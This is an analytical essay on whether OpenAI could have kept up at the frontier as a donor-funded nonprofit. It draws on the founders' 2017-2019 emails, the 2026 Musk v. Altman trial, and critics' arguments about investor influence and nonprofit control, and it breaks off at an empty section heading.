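# If OpenAI Had Remained a Nonprofit Research Laboratory

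## OpenAI's nonprofit years and the question of what else could have happened

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. It began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory funded by donations. In March 2019 it opened a for-profit arm to raise money from investors, and by the spring of 2026 that business was worth $852 billion. The company defends the change by saying that donations could never have paid for the work. That is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if some past event had gone differently, and much of the argument over OpenAI depends on whether it is true. The founders gave up little by changing course if a donor-funded laboratory, with no investors and no products to sell, would have fallen hopelessly behind within a few years, but they gave up a good deal if it could have kept up or if falling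 behind would have done no harm.

### From donations to shares

In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said its goal was to advance digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, and Sam Altman, then head of the startup investor Y Combinator, were co-chairs. Ilya Sutskever, a machine-learning researcher from Google, directed the research, and Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, was chief technology officer. Their backers had committed $1 billion, but the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else, according to OpenAI's later account in Fortune (2024). The founders also wrote in the announcement that they wanted a "leading research institution" that could put a good outcome for all ahead of its own interest,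 so a nonprofit that fell far behind would have missed one of its founding aims.

Three weeks before OpenAI's launch, Musk wrote to Altman that the nonprofit structure did not seem optimal and that an ordinary corporation with a nonprofit beside it was probably better. The email appears in a timeline that OpenAI (2024) published during a lawsuit with Musk, which also documents how the other founders came to a similar view in 2017. The laboratory was then training a program to play the video game Dota 2 and needed far more compute (the computing power used to train and run AI models) than it had planned for. In July, Sutskever estimated that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which OpenAI defines as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, would take up to $10 billion in hardware. Nine days later, Brockman outlined a path to Musk in which OpenAI would remain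 a nonprofit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit company doing research and hardware from 2018, and become a government project at some unknown date.

Musk and OpenAI's other leaders agreed to create a for-profit but disagreed about who would control it. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the role of chief executive. He withheld funding during the talks, and OpenAI says that another donor, Reid Hoffman, covered salaries and operations. Musk also had his wealth manager register a public benefit corporation, a company that must by law pursue a stated public purpose as well as its owners' returns. On 20 September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk replied nine minutes later that they could either do something on their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit",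 and that he would give no more money until they firmly committed to staying. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

OpenAI continued as a nonprofit for another eighteen months. Musk proposed merging it into Tesla, the others refused, and he resigned as co-chair in February 2018. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher who attended the farewell meeting, testified that Musk told the staff he was leaving because Tesla would soon be competing with OpenAI for engineers and because OpenAI was making too little progress against DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

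In March 2019 OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit. The law scholars Murray and Andhov explain in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (2026) that investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and more than $13 billion over time. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and two years later proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the company. It dropped that plan in May 2025.

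A new structure replaced it on 28 October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the company became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. At closing, the Foundation held 26 percent of the shares, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time, though nearly all of its own directors also sit on the company's board. Murray and Andhov accept that the Foundation formally controls the company, but argue that in practice OpenAI is now "a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder".

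### What the trial settled

Musk sued in February 2024. His main claim was that his gifts had created a charitable trust, which legally obliges the recipient to use the money for its stated charitable purpose. In March 2025, federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring, writing that whether such a trust ever existed "remains a toss-up" (Law360, *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*). At a hearing in January 2026, she said there was "plenty of evidence" that OpenAI's leaders had given assurances about keeping the nonprofit structure (New India Abroad), and she let the case go to trial.

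*Musk v. Altman* opened in Oakland, California, at the end of April 2026. The judge split the trial into a liability phase, with a jury whose verdict would only advise her, and a remedies phase, which she would decide alone. Musk asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their positions, undo past transactions where the original mission required it, and make the defendants hand over up to $134 billion.

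On 18 May, the nine jurors took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted their finding and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The time limit was three years. The Decoder (2026) reported that the jurors answered only the questions about timing on their verdict form and did not decide the allegations themselves.

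Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested that Musk would struggle, because when the time limit ran out is a question of fact and there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Murray and Andhov expect any appeal to stay equally narrow and focus on when a reasonable plaintiff should have noticed that OpenAI had changed.

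A verdict on the merits would also have left open what would have happened had OpenAI remained a nonprofit. The legal questions were what the founders had promised and whether they had kept to it. OpenAI's lawyers argued that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, but a court could answer those questions without working out how much compute donations could have bought.

The trial matters here mainly for the evidence it produced. Sutskever testified that nobody had ever promised that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, and that "the mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure". Musk said that "it's not OK to steal a charity". Sutskever, Brockman and Musk all had large financial interests in the dispute. Sutskever put his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, Brockman's is worth about $30 billion, and Musk owns a competitor, xAI.

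The messages and private notes of 2017 and 2018 deserve more weight than anything the witnesses said in 2026, because they were written before anyone knew which structure would succeed. However, the public has seen them in excerpts that each side chose for itself. Musk's lawyers quoted him speaking of an "essentially philanthropic endeavor" on a 2017 call. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reprints the longer note of that call, in which Musk asks how to move from a nonprofit to something philanthropic that is also a corporation.

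### How much business a nonprofit can hold

Daniel Hemel, a tax lawyer who testified for OpenAI, complicated the idea of staying a nonprofit. He found that 92 percent of the 100 largest charities in the United States had for-profit subsidiaries. He said it was not unusual for the subsidiary to be larger than its parent, and gave the example of the trust that runs a school for underprivileged children in Pennsylvania and owns the Hershey candy company, worth some $30 billion. Wang reports that in most of the cases Hemel examined, the charity had less control over its subsidiary than OpenAI's nonprofit has over OpenAI's.

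Hemel was one side's expert, and a count of subsidiaries does not show how large or central each one is. Hershey is also an awkward comparison because the candy company funds the school but does not do the teaching. OpenAI moved its research, which was the charity's purpose, into the same company that took on investors.

Still, Hemel's figures make it hard to treat "nonprofit" and "for-profit" as the only two options. The range starts with a pure nonprofit funded by gifts and grants, followed by a nonprofit that charges for the use of its models, has no shareholders and spends any surplus on research. The capped-profit company of 2019 is much closer to the for-profit end, and the present arrangement, in which the charity owns about a quarter of an otherwise conventional company, is closer still. The donor-funded laboratory is therefore the strictest case to test, and even if it fails, a nonprofit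 with paying customers might have succeeded.

### Three branch points

The answer also depends on the branch point, the moment when the imagined history diverges from the real one. There are three plausible candidates.

September 2017 is the earliest point at which OpenAI might have settled on remaining a nonprofit. Brockman and Sutskever did not choose the nonprofit then, although Altman's email to Musk reads as if the founders had. In early October Shivon Zilis, who acted as go-between, told them that Musk wanted them to "commit" to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, promising not to quit for some time and agreeing not to solicit staff away. They never accepted. Brockman wrote in his notes on 6 November that they could not claim to be committed, because if they formed a company three months later "then it was a lie". In the same notes he ranked a public benefit corporation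 with a suitable control structure first, a nonprofit "w/ lots of funding" second, and quitting to start something else third.

This first alternative history requires two of the founders to settle for their second choice, which is plausible. Sutskever said at the time that he could be happy in a nonprofit, the team then tried to raise money for it, and in January 2018 Brockman was still telling Musk that they must try their best to remain one. OpenAI concedes that Musk might have resumed his funding if they had agreed to his conditions. The laboratory in this scenario is small, with 55 staff and 600 graphics processors (the chips used to train AI models) in the summer of 2017, and it has not yet built the language models that made OpenAI famous.

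By March 2019, the second candidate date, Musk had left and OpenAI had spent more than a year looking for large sums. Altman had told Musk in December 2018 that OpenAI had enough money for about two more years, even with aggressive growth. If it had turned investors away, it would have carried on much as before and run short of money around the end of 2020. This is the cleanest of the three cases because it removes only the investors and leaves the people, the research and the competitors as they were.

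The third branch point lies between the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 and the restructuring of 2025, a period that includes the board's brief dismissal of Altman in November 2023. By then OpenAI had not been a donor-funded laboratory for over three years. It could have become one again, which is roughly what Musk asked the court to order, or it could have kept the cap on profits and the nonprofit's control as they were. The question here is whether a laboratory that had become a leader with investors' money could remain one without it. Even if that was unlikely, it would prove little about 2019, when staying among the leaders cost far less.

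### What stays fixed, and what counts as keeping up

In each case the source of the money changes, and so do the things that depend on it, such as pay, products and the freedom to publish. Compute would still have become more important, whatever OpenAI's legal form. In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that a large cluster had once let a laboratory run more experiments but not bigger ones, so an academic group could compete with Google. Once researchers learned to combine hundreds of processors in a single experiment, the smallest cluster that could compete grew ten- to a hundredfold.

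The other assumption, that rivals would have progressed at the same pace, is shakier. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, Musk founded xAI after leaving OpenAI, and ChatGPT's success set off a spending boom across the industry. Without a commercial OpenAI, some of this would probably have happened later or on a smaller scale, and a donor-funded laboratory would have faced less competition. Holding rivals' progress fixed may therefore make the test harder for the nonprofit than it would have been in practice, especially after 2022.

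"Keeping up" is measured here by distance from the frontier, meaning the most capable general AI models at a given date and the few laboratories that build them. A laboratory is *at the frontier* if its best model is no more than about six months behind the leader's, and *near the frontier* if the gap is between six months and two years. It is *marginal* if the gap is longer or if it trains no general models of its own. These cut-offs are conventions, and they describe only a laboratory's models. A marginal laboratory may still have influence through its research or its advice to governments.

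Even this measure fits the first years only loosely, because there were hardly any general models to rank. On 31 January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman replied the same evening that the past five years had produced two major demonstrations of working systems, DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero and OpenAI's own Dota player. Musk was looking at resources, but judged by results, as Brockman did, the nonprofit of early 2018 had a fair claim to be at the frontier.

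## The argument that OpenAI had to grow to keep its influence

In an email to Musk in early 2018, Brockman defended the nonprofit's results but said OpenAI needed a major expansion. The founders largely agreed that it needed money, and OpenAI's leaders developed that shared view into the defence they still give for the change of 2019. They argue that a laboratory must be at the frontier to influence how AI develops, so earning the money to stay there serves the mission.

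1. Leading results require large amounts of compute. Sutskever told the jury in 2026 that "to make progress in AI, you need a big computer", as O'Brien reported in *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (2026).
2. Donations cannot pay for that compute. Replying to Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) said that it had needed billions of dollars per year, far more than any of the founders thought the nonprofit could raise.
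3. A laboratory that falls behind loses its say over how AI develops. In its Charter, the statement of principles it published in April 2018, OpenAI wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".
4. Taking investors' money therefore served the mission. Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise what safe and powerful AI would cost, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*.

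Altman held part of this view before OpenAI existed. In May 2015 he wrote to Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The reasoning about compute came two years later.

Sutskever explained the need for a big computer much better in two emails to Musk in the summer of 2017 than he did at the trial. At the trial he pointed to the brain's hundred billion neurons and hundred trillion connections. That may persuade a jury that intelligence takes a lot of hardware, but it does not explain why a good university group could once keep up with Google and then no longer could.

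### How universities lost parity with Google

By June 2017, Sutskever had more or less reversed his earlier view that ideas mattered more than hardware. In February 2016 he had told Musk, in an email that OpenAI later published, that nobody could yet build AI because the field lacked key ideas. He wrote that top people produced those ideas, and that massive clusters of computers were worth having but mattered less.

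Sutskever began his email of 12 June 2017 by saying that a laboratory can use a large cluster to run many experiments at once or to run one big experiment quickly. He attributed 95 percent of progress to the big, fast experiments. Until shortly before he wrote, however, researchers could not spread a single experiment efficiently over many machines, so Google's extra computers gave it no great advantage.

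Suppose that a university has one machine, Google has a hundred, and a typical experiment takes ten days. If each experiment has to fit on one machine, both finish it in ten days. Once engineers can link the machines, Google can finish in ten days an experiment that would take the university a thousand. Sutskever based his ten- to hundredfold estimate for the smallest competitive cluster on a jump of about this size. OpenAI had already run into this problem. Each experiment on the one-against-one version of Dota 2 used more than 1,000 processor cores, and the full game, with five players on each side, would need experiments at least ten times larger. Sutskever wanted ten times as many graphics processors within two months.

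In his email of 12 July, Sutskever argued that a poorer laboratory could not make up for having less computing power by running its experiments for longer. AI breakthroughs, he wrote, had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. If an experiment takes longer, researchers struggle to keep everything in their heads and improve on it, and if it takes less time, they use a bigger model. The amount of computing a laboratory can do in about ten days therefore limits what it can discover. He compared this to physics, where cleverness cannot make up for a particle accelerator that is too small.

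The ten-day rule is a generalisation about human patience, so a laboratory could choose to run experiments for longer, but how much it would gain depends on its rival's computing power. Sutskever estimated that DeepMind had rented 5,000 graphics processors for AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go. With its 600, OpenAI could have done ten days of that computing in about twelve weeks, which is slow but possible. He also estimated that Google Brain, Google's other main AI group, had around 100,000 processors. If Brain had used them all for one experiment, OpenAI would have needed more than four years to match ten days of its work.

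These figures come from a competitor's guesses about other people's hardware, in an email that asked for money. Sutskever also predicted that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years, which did not happen. His main claim about compute has held up much better, and if anything he underestimated the cost. His figure for AGI was $10 billion, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the compute commitments of Anthropic alone at roughly $800 billion.

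Sutskever's immediate request was to go from 600 processors to 5,000. The increase would cost at most $12 million in hardware and $5 million to $6 million to run for a year, well within what donors had shown they would give. But spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially every year after that, so the premise that donations could not pay for compute was a forecast about later years. Musk had not entirely given up on donations in January 2018, when he wrote that a major expansion of OpenAI would require "a major increase in funds donated" and more credible people on the board.

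Universities were still active in research. On 31 January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's first researchers and by then in charge of AI at Tesla, sent Musk submission figures for a leading deep learning conference. Google had submitted 83 papers, and Berkeley, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and MIT between 20 and 30 each. Karpathy called this an imperfect measure, and a count of papers does not show which ones mattered. It does suggest that universities kept contributing ideas well after they lost the ability to run the largest experiments.

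### Why falling behind might do harm

The figures alarmed Musk. He forwarded them to OpenAI's leaders with his warning of "certain failure" and added that everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance". He also asked Karpathy what he would do. Karpathy replied late that night with the most worrying version of the argument, in which a laboratory that falls behind can make matters worse.

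Karpathy wrote that OpenAI's funding model could not reach the scale needed to compete seriously with Google. DeepMind's operating expenses in 2016 had been about $250 million before any spending on compute, and its parent company, with a profit of around $20 billion, could easily afford them. The basic algorithms of AI had changed little since the 1990s, and anyone could quickly copy a published improvement. A new method was therefore most valuable to whoever had the computers to run it at scale. A laboratory that could not compete but kept publishing openly might only be helping Google "for free".

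If Karpathy was right, a small, open OpenAI would have done harm, because its best work would have strengthened the company it was founded to balance. But the harm comes from publishing new methods, which a nonprofit can stop doing. About ten weeks later, OpenAI said in its Charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its ordinary publishing and to make sharing work on safety, policy and standards more important. Karpathy's point also assumes that a stronger Google is bad for the world, or at least worse than a stronger OpenAI. Musk and Altman believed this from the start, but it is a judgement about Google that facts about compute cannot support.

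Karpathy preferred attaching OpenAI to Tesla and paying for the research from car sales to turning it into a for-profit, as OpenAI eventually did. He thought a for-profit would probably attract a lot of investment, but that building a product would take attention away from research, that OpenAI might never catch up with Google, and that investors might push it "in the wrong directions". Musk forwarded this to Sutskever and Brockman as "exactly right". Karpathy and Musk both worked for Tesla, so their preference for it is not surprising, and Karpathy's doubts about investors are more informative than his choice of Tesla.

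Musk was blunter on 26 December 2018, when he wrote to Sutskever and Brockman that he put the probability of OpenAI being relevant to DeepMind and Google at 0 percent, "Not 1%", without a dramatic change in execution and resources. He said even several hundred million dollars would not be enough, because this "needs billions per year immediately or forget it". He compared OpenAI with Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, which he considered hopelessly behind SpaceX.

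OpenAI has quoted this email in its defence ever since, and the email is good evidence that OpenAI's largest early donor did not believe gifts of the usual size could work. But Musk's forecast was too pessimistic. Microsoft's first investment was $1 billion, not the billions per year he said were needed, and OpenAI did not become irrelevant. Staying near the frontier for the next year or two would therefore have required less than Musk claimed, although still several times what the nonprofit had ever raised.

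### What a leading laboratory can influence

OpenAI published the Charter eleven months before it announced the capped-profit company, so the premise about influence dates from its time as a pure nonprofit. That makes the premise harder to dismiss as an excuse for taking money. But Altman was already designing an investment with capped returns by March 2018, according to a message from Zilis to Musk, and OpenAI probably knew what working at the cutting edge would cost when it wrote the Charter. The Charter doesn't explain why advocacy would be insufficient, so the reasons have to come from what the founders wrote elsewhere and from OpenAI's later statements.

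The most ambitious reason is that whoever builds AGI decides what it will be like. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that with enough funding OpenAI had a real chance at "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". This is a claim about being first, or very nearly first, to build AGI, so it supports much more spending than a claim about being respected or consulted would.

A leading laboratory also faces new questions about release and safety before its rivals do, and its answers may become normal practice. Altman (2026) writes in *Our principles* that OpenAI's worry about releasing the weights, or trained parameters, of its language model GPT-2 was misplaced. But it led the company to "iterative deployment", the strategy of releasing systems in stages so that society can adapt to each level of capability. This supports the view that a laboratory needs a leading model to shape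 release practice. It also shows that a nonprofit could have such a model, since OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, a month before it announced the capped-profit company.

Governments are another audience. Officials who want to know what AI will soon be able to do have good reason to ask the people building it, who learn things that outsiders cannot. Brockman, however, thought that OpenAI's advantage with governments came from its legal form. In January 2018 he emailed Musk that the laboratory's "biggest tool" was the moral high ground, and that governments often mistrusted recommendations from companies. He wanted to offer them trusted and unbiased advice, and to keep other laboratories honest by example. If Brockman was right, commercial money helps a laboratory gain the knowledge that makes its advice worth having, but also makes governments less likely to trust that advice.

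Leading results also attract researchers. In February 2016 Musk urged Sutskever to achieve something significant within six to nine months so that "key talent around the world" would take notice. Researchers drawn by one result help produce the next, and a laboratory that stops producing results can lose staff faster than its budget alone would suggest. Those departures would speed its decline, but the argument assumes that researchers care more about results than about the mission or the freedom to publish.

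Finally, a laboratory with the most capable models can study them directly. Altman writes that AI's emergent behaviours, which appear without anyone designing them, will become increasingly hard to predict as the technology advances. If some dangers show up only in the largest models, safety researchers without such models will find them late or need a company's permission to look. This reason is more closely connected to compute than the others. But access to very capable models may be enough, because a laboratory six months behind the leader might still learn most of what it needed to know.

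As a laboratory falls behind, it probably loses some kinds of influence faster than others. Setting the initial conditions of AGI might require a lead of some months, while a safety researcher with a year-old model can still do useful work. Musk's 0 percent and the Charter's "must" both leave out this partial influence. The argument is strongest if influence drops sharply just behind the frontier and much weaker if it declines gradually.

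### Anthropic's version

Anthropic makes a similar case with more conditions. Lawfare quotes the company's constitution for Claude, which sets out the values Anthropic wants its models to have and calls the company's position "a calculated bet." Anthropic argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety.

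This wording improves on the Charter's because it includes a comparison. OpenAI asserted in 2018 that advocacy would be insufficient, while Anthropic asks who would be at the frontier if Anthropic were not. The comparison is less favourable to OpenAI in 2019 than it sounds, because Google was already at the frontier and would have stayed, so OpenAI could join it but not replace it. An additional careful laboratory helps if its good influence on the others outweighs the harm of the extra competition speeding them up. Anthropic's rise also complicates the comparison, because a safety-focused laboratory other than OpenAI did reach the frontier, though it might never have existed if OpenAI had remained small.

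Anthropic, like OpenAI's present company, is a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, gives its public purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warns investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

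Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators on its own but will accept the rest of a plan for pacing frontier development only if the whole industry does. The company also claims that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI. If he is right, a laboratory at the frontier has a say in any agreement to slow down but little freedom to slow down before one is reached.

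### From relevance to the mission

The argument assumes that leading results need very large amounts of compute, that donors could not have paid for it, and that a laboratory loses its influence when it falls behind. These premises can be tested, at least roughly, against training costs, offers from donors and the record of smaller laboratories. But even if all three are true, they show only that OpenAI would have become irrelevant without investors' money, and a company can be extremely relevant while doing nothing for its mission, or while damaging it. The Charter's statement that advocacy "alone" is insufficient implies that a laboratory at the frontier is necessary, but not that it is enough.

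The argument assumes, among other things, that investors leave the laboratory free to use its influence for the mission. Karpathy doubted this in 2018, and critics of OpenAI deny it. The cap on returns and the nonprofit's control were supposed to secure that freedom, so the argument is most plausible for the 2019 arrangement. When OpenAI announced that arrangement, it also said that it would concentrate on new technology rather than commercial products. An argument for accepting capped investment on those terms does not automatically justify turning ChatGPT into a mass-market business or removing the cap in 2025. Each of those later steps needs its own evidence that OpenAI would otherwise have fallen behind.

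The argument also depends on an unstated claim, that the mission needed OpenAI in particular. In the Charter, OpenAI said that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build beneficial AGI. It also promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did, for example one with a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposes OpenAI's restructuring, quotes Brockman as saying that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". A defender can fairly answer that the promise to stop is worth more from a leader, because only a laboratory in the race has anything to give up. But on that reasoning, the lead is valuable because of what OpenAI could obtain by giving it up.

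It was at least conceivable that OpenAI would act on the promise. Sutskever testified that OpenAI briefly approached Anthropic about a possible takeover or absorption in November 2023, just after the board dismissed Altman, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Musk v. Altman trial week 3* (2026). The approach was made during a crisis and came to nothing, so it is weak evidence about what OpenAI would do in the situation the Charter describes.

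More recently, OpenAI has given other reasons for its size. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) argued that the nonprofit's shares would give it "expanded resources" for its work. Altman's principles of April 2026 do not repeat the requirement to be at the cutting edge. He says the company buys enormous amounts of compute because it believes in universal prosperity, and that no AI laboratory "can ensure a good future alone". Money for charity and cheap AI for everyone may be good reasons to run a large company, but they are separate from the argument about influence. A foundation can be funded by a company that has no influence over AI, and the public can get useful AI from another developer.

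The influence argument depends on both how much influence a laboratory has and how much of it the laboratory can use for the mission. If commercial OpenAI has five times the influence that the nonprofit would have had, and the nonprofit could have used all of its influence for the mission, the company does more for the mission only if it can use more than a fifth of its influence that way. The share must be higher still if the company's growth made the race faster. The founders' emails contain a good deal of evidence that money would increase OpenAI's influence, but almost none about what share of that influence it could still use for the mission.

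## The argument that influence gained through business cannot serve the mission

Most critics of OpenAI accept that investors' money bought it influence, but they doubt that the company can use much of that influence for the mission. They tend to argue both that investors and customers change an organisation's goals and that control passes to whoever supplies the money. They also say that a laboratory stays relevant through fast releases, secrecy and lobbying, which the founders wanted the mission to restrain. Some add that the mission never required a laboratory at the frontier.

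These claims weaken the influence argument by different amounts. Suppose again that the company has five times the influence the nonprofit would have had, so it does more for the mission if it devotes more than a fifth of that influence to it. Changed motives reduce the share it devotes, perhaps only from a half to a third, which still leaves the company ahead. Investors who gain control can reduce the share to whatever suits them. Harm from racing has to be subtracted from the good the company does, so a company that does twice as much good as the nonprofit would have done loses its advantage if it also does harm equal to the nonprofit's contribution. And if the nonprofit could have served the mission well without leading models, the company's advantage was less than fivefold to begin with.

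### What money does to motives

The founders worried about motives before OpenAI had a name. In June 2015 Altman proposed to Musk that researchers receive a large financial reward "uncorrelated to what they build", which he thought would remove some of the conflict. The first offer letters therefore came with a stake in Y Combinator's startups. Musk objected that even this muddied people's incentives.

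Two years later, the prospect of shares in OpenAI itself affected Sutskever and Brockman. In their email of 20 September 2017, which warned Musk about absolute control, they admitted that they had let the idea of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. They also admitted that they had not pressed him on control because they thought their equity was good enough. They wrote this at the time and to their own discredit, so it is better evidence than most of the court testimony. The email also shows that people can notice when money is influencing them and resist it, since raising the issue put the deal at risk.

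Four months later, Karpathy warned about outside pressure from investors. Former staff describe a more gradual change inside OpenAI. Rosie Campbell, who joined in 2021 and worked on preparations for AGI, testified in May 2026 that people there had commonly talked about AGI and safety, but that OpenAI became "more like a product-focused organization" (quoted in TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*). Jan Leike, a prominent safety researcher, said when he left that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Techyes (2024).

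Both had left OpenAI, and people who leave are more likely to be unhappy with its direction than those who stay. Growth could also explain part of the change, because a company with thousands of employees will not feel like a research group of a hundred. Still, their account fits Karpathy's prediction that products would take attention away from research.

Anthony Aguirre, head of the AI governance organisation Future of Life Institute, is more cynical. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) reports that after the verdict he asked whether anyone believed "love of humanity" was driving any of this, and answered that it was power. If he is right about the founders too, investors did not corrupt them, and keeping OpenAI a nonprofit would have helped less than critics hope.

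OpenAI's defenders can answer that donors have wishes too. Musk gave more than anyone else, asked for control and stopped paying when he did not get it. A laboratory that depends on one rich man may be less independent than one with a million customers, none of whom can threaten to shut it down. The company also tried to limit what investors could expect. Altman told Musk in March 2019 that the first investors all understood they "should never expect a profit", and they signed agreements that put the Charter ahead of their financial stake.

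Changed motives therefore weaken the influence argument but do not defeat it. In the example above, the nonprofit would do better only if business diverted more than four-fifths of the company's influence from the mission. The testimony about products shows that the company changed direction, but nobody has tried to measure by how much.

### Who controls a company that needs money

The most detailed argument about control is the open letter that Not for Private Gain (2025) sent to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in April 2025, when OpenAI was planning to end the nonprofit's control of the business. Page Hedley, who had advised OpenAI on policy and ethics in 2017 and 2018, signed it with nine other former employees. The other signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. Hedley worried most about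 who would own and control the technology once it existed, according to the Associated Press article *Ex-OpenAI workers ask California and Delaware AGs to block for-profit conversion*.

The signatories start from OpenAI's articles of incorporation, which give its purpose as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. They agree that building AGI is one useful way to do that, because nobody is better placed to make AGI safe than the organisation building it. But they expect the interests of investors and of humanity to diverge at some point. The founders dealt with this by making building AGI legally subordinate to the charitable purpose. The nonprofit's directors owed their duty to the public, and the attorneys general could enforce it. Under the proposed plan, the company's directors would have balanced the public benefit against shareholders' interests, and only shareholders could have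 sued them for getting the balance wrong.

OpenAI replied that it needed a conventional structure to compete. The signatories answer that a competitive advantage serves the mission only if humanity is better off when OpenAI wins than when a rival does. In their view, the nonprofit's duty to put humanity first was the main difference between OpenAI and its rivals, so giving up that duty in order to win would remove the main reason for wanting OpenAI to win.

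Altman and Musk wanted a counterweight to Google because they distrusted a company that answered to shareholders. If investors come to decide what OpenAI does, its success adds another company of the same kind. Their argument for a counterweight then fails, however much influence OpenAI has, unless its leaders are more careful than Google's for reasons unrelated to its structure.

But the letter does not oppose taking investors' money. It describes the 2019 structure as a way to use market forces without letting them overwhelm the charity, and says in a note that a commercial company could in principle build AGI responsibly. Musk similarly testified that he had not opposed a for-profit arm as long as "the tail shouldn't wag the dog", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and that he expected it to close once AGI was "figured out". OpenAI's lawyer suggested in reply that Musk's safety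 concerns grew whenever someone else was in charge, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). That is a reason to distrust Musk as a witness, but the argument about control does not depend on his sincerity.

A critic who uses the letter to argue against the 2019 choice has to show that the first investment led to the loss of control. There is some evidence that it did. According to Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, the money investors put in during late 2024, $6.6 billion in total, would become debt unless OpenAI turned itself into a more traditional business with no cap on profits. Microsoft had earlier accepted a capped return and no seat on the nonprofit's board, so it had no formal say in how OpenAI was run. But investors can have influence without board seats, because a company that must keep raising money has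 to offer terms that the next investors will accept.

OpenAI said that its old structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission. The signatories reply, convincingly, that the board could already consider investors' interests whenever doing so helped the mission, and was barred only from favouring them at the mission's expense.

The board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023 tested the nonprofit's control more directly. On paper, the board had great power, and Altman had told Musk a year earlier that it could even cancel all equity if safety required it. Tasha McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, testified that she had been cautiously optimistic about a structure built to resist pressure from investors. But the dismissal coincided with an offer that let employees sell their shares. As TechCrunch reports, the staff began to side with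 Altman, Microsoft worked to restore the status quo, and the board gave in.

McCauley also gave a different explanation for the failure. She testified that the directors could not trust what Altman told them and did not learn beforehand of the decision to launch ChatGPT. TechCrunch reports that Altman also lied to another director about whether McCauley wanted to remove Helen Toner, a board member who had published a paper that implied some criticism of OpenAI's safety policy. A chief executive can also mislead the board of a charity that has no investors, but investors and employees with shares made it much harder for this board to act once it had lost confidence in Altman.

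The attorneys general later restored part of what the original plan would have removed. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission. A committee of the nonprofit can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The company also had to adopt the Charter, including the promise to stop competing and assist another project. The group's organisers called the result a substantial improvement and wrote that OpenAI had mostly kept its ability to ensure that AGI is built safely but had lost some of its guardrails.

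Critics of the outcome worry about what might happen under pressure. Other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The nonprofit also receives extra shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which gives the charity itself a reason to prefer speed. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology no longer exclude AGI.

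Ebrahim goes further and says that the nonprofit gave up nearly three-quarters of its control, because it now owns about a quarter of the stock. That overstates the loss, since the nonprofit's power to appoint the directors does not depend on its shareholding. His better point is that the two boards overlap, so their members would largely have to oversee themselves. He also shows that regulators have asked for more in the past. When the Californian health insurer Health Net became a for-profit company in 1992, they required it to transfer 80 percent of its equity to a foundation.

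On this evidence, control has shifted partly, but not completely, to the people who supply the money. A complete shift would defeat the influence argument as the founders made it. Nearly the same group of people has duties to both the charity and the company, so with a partial shift the argument depends on how that group acts when those duties conflict.

### Conduct in a race

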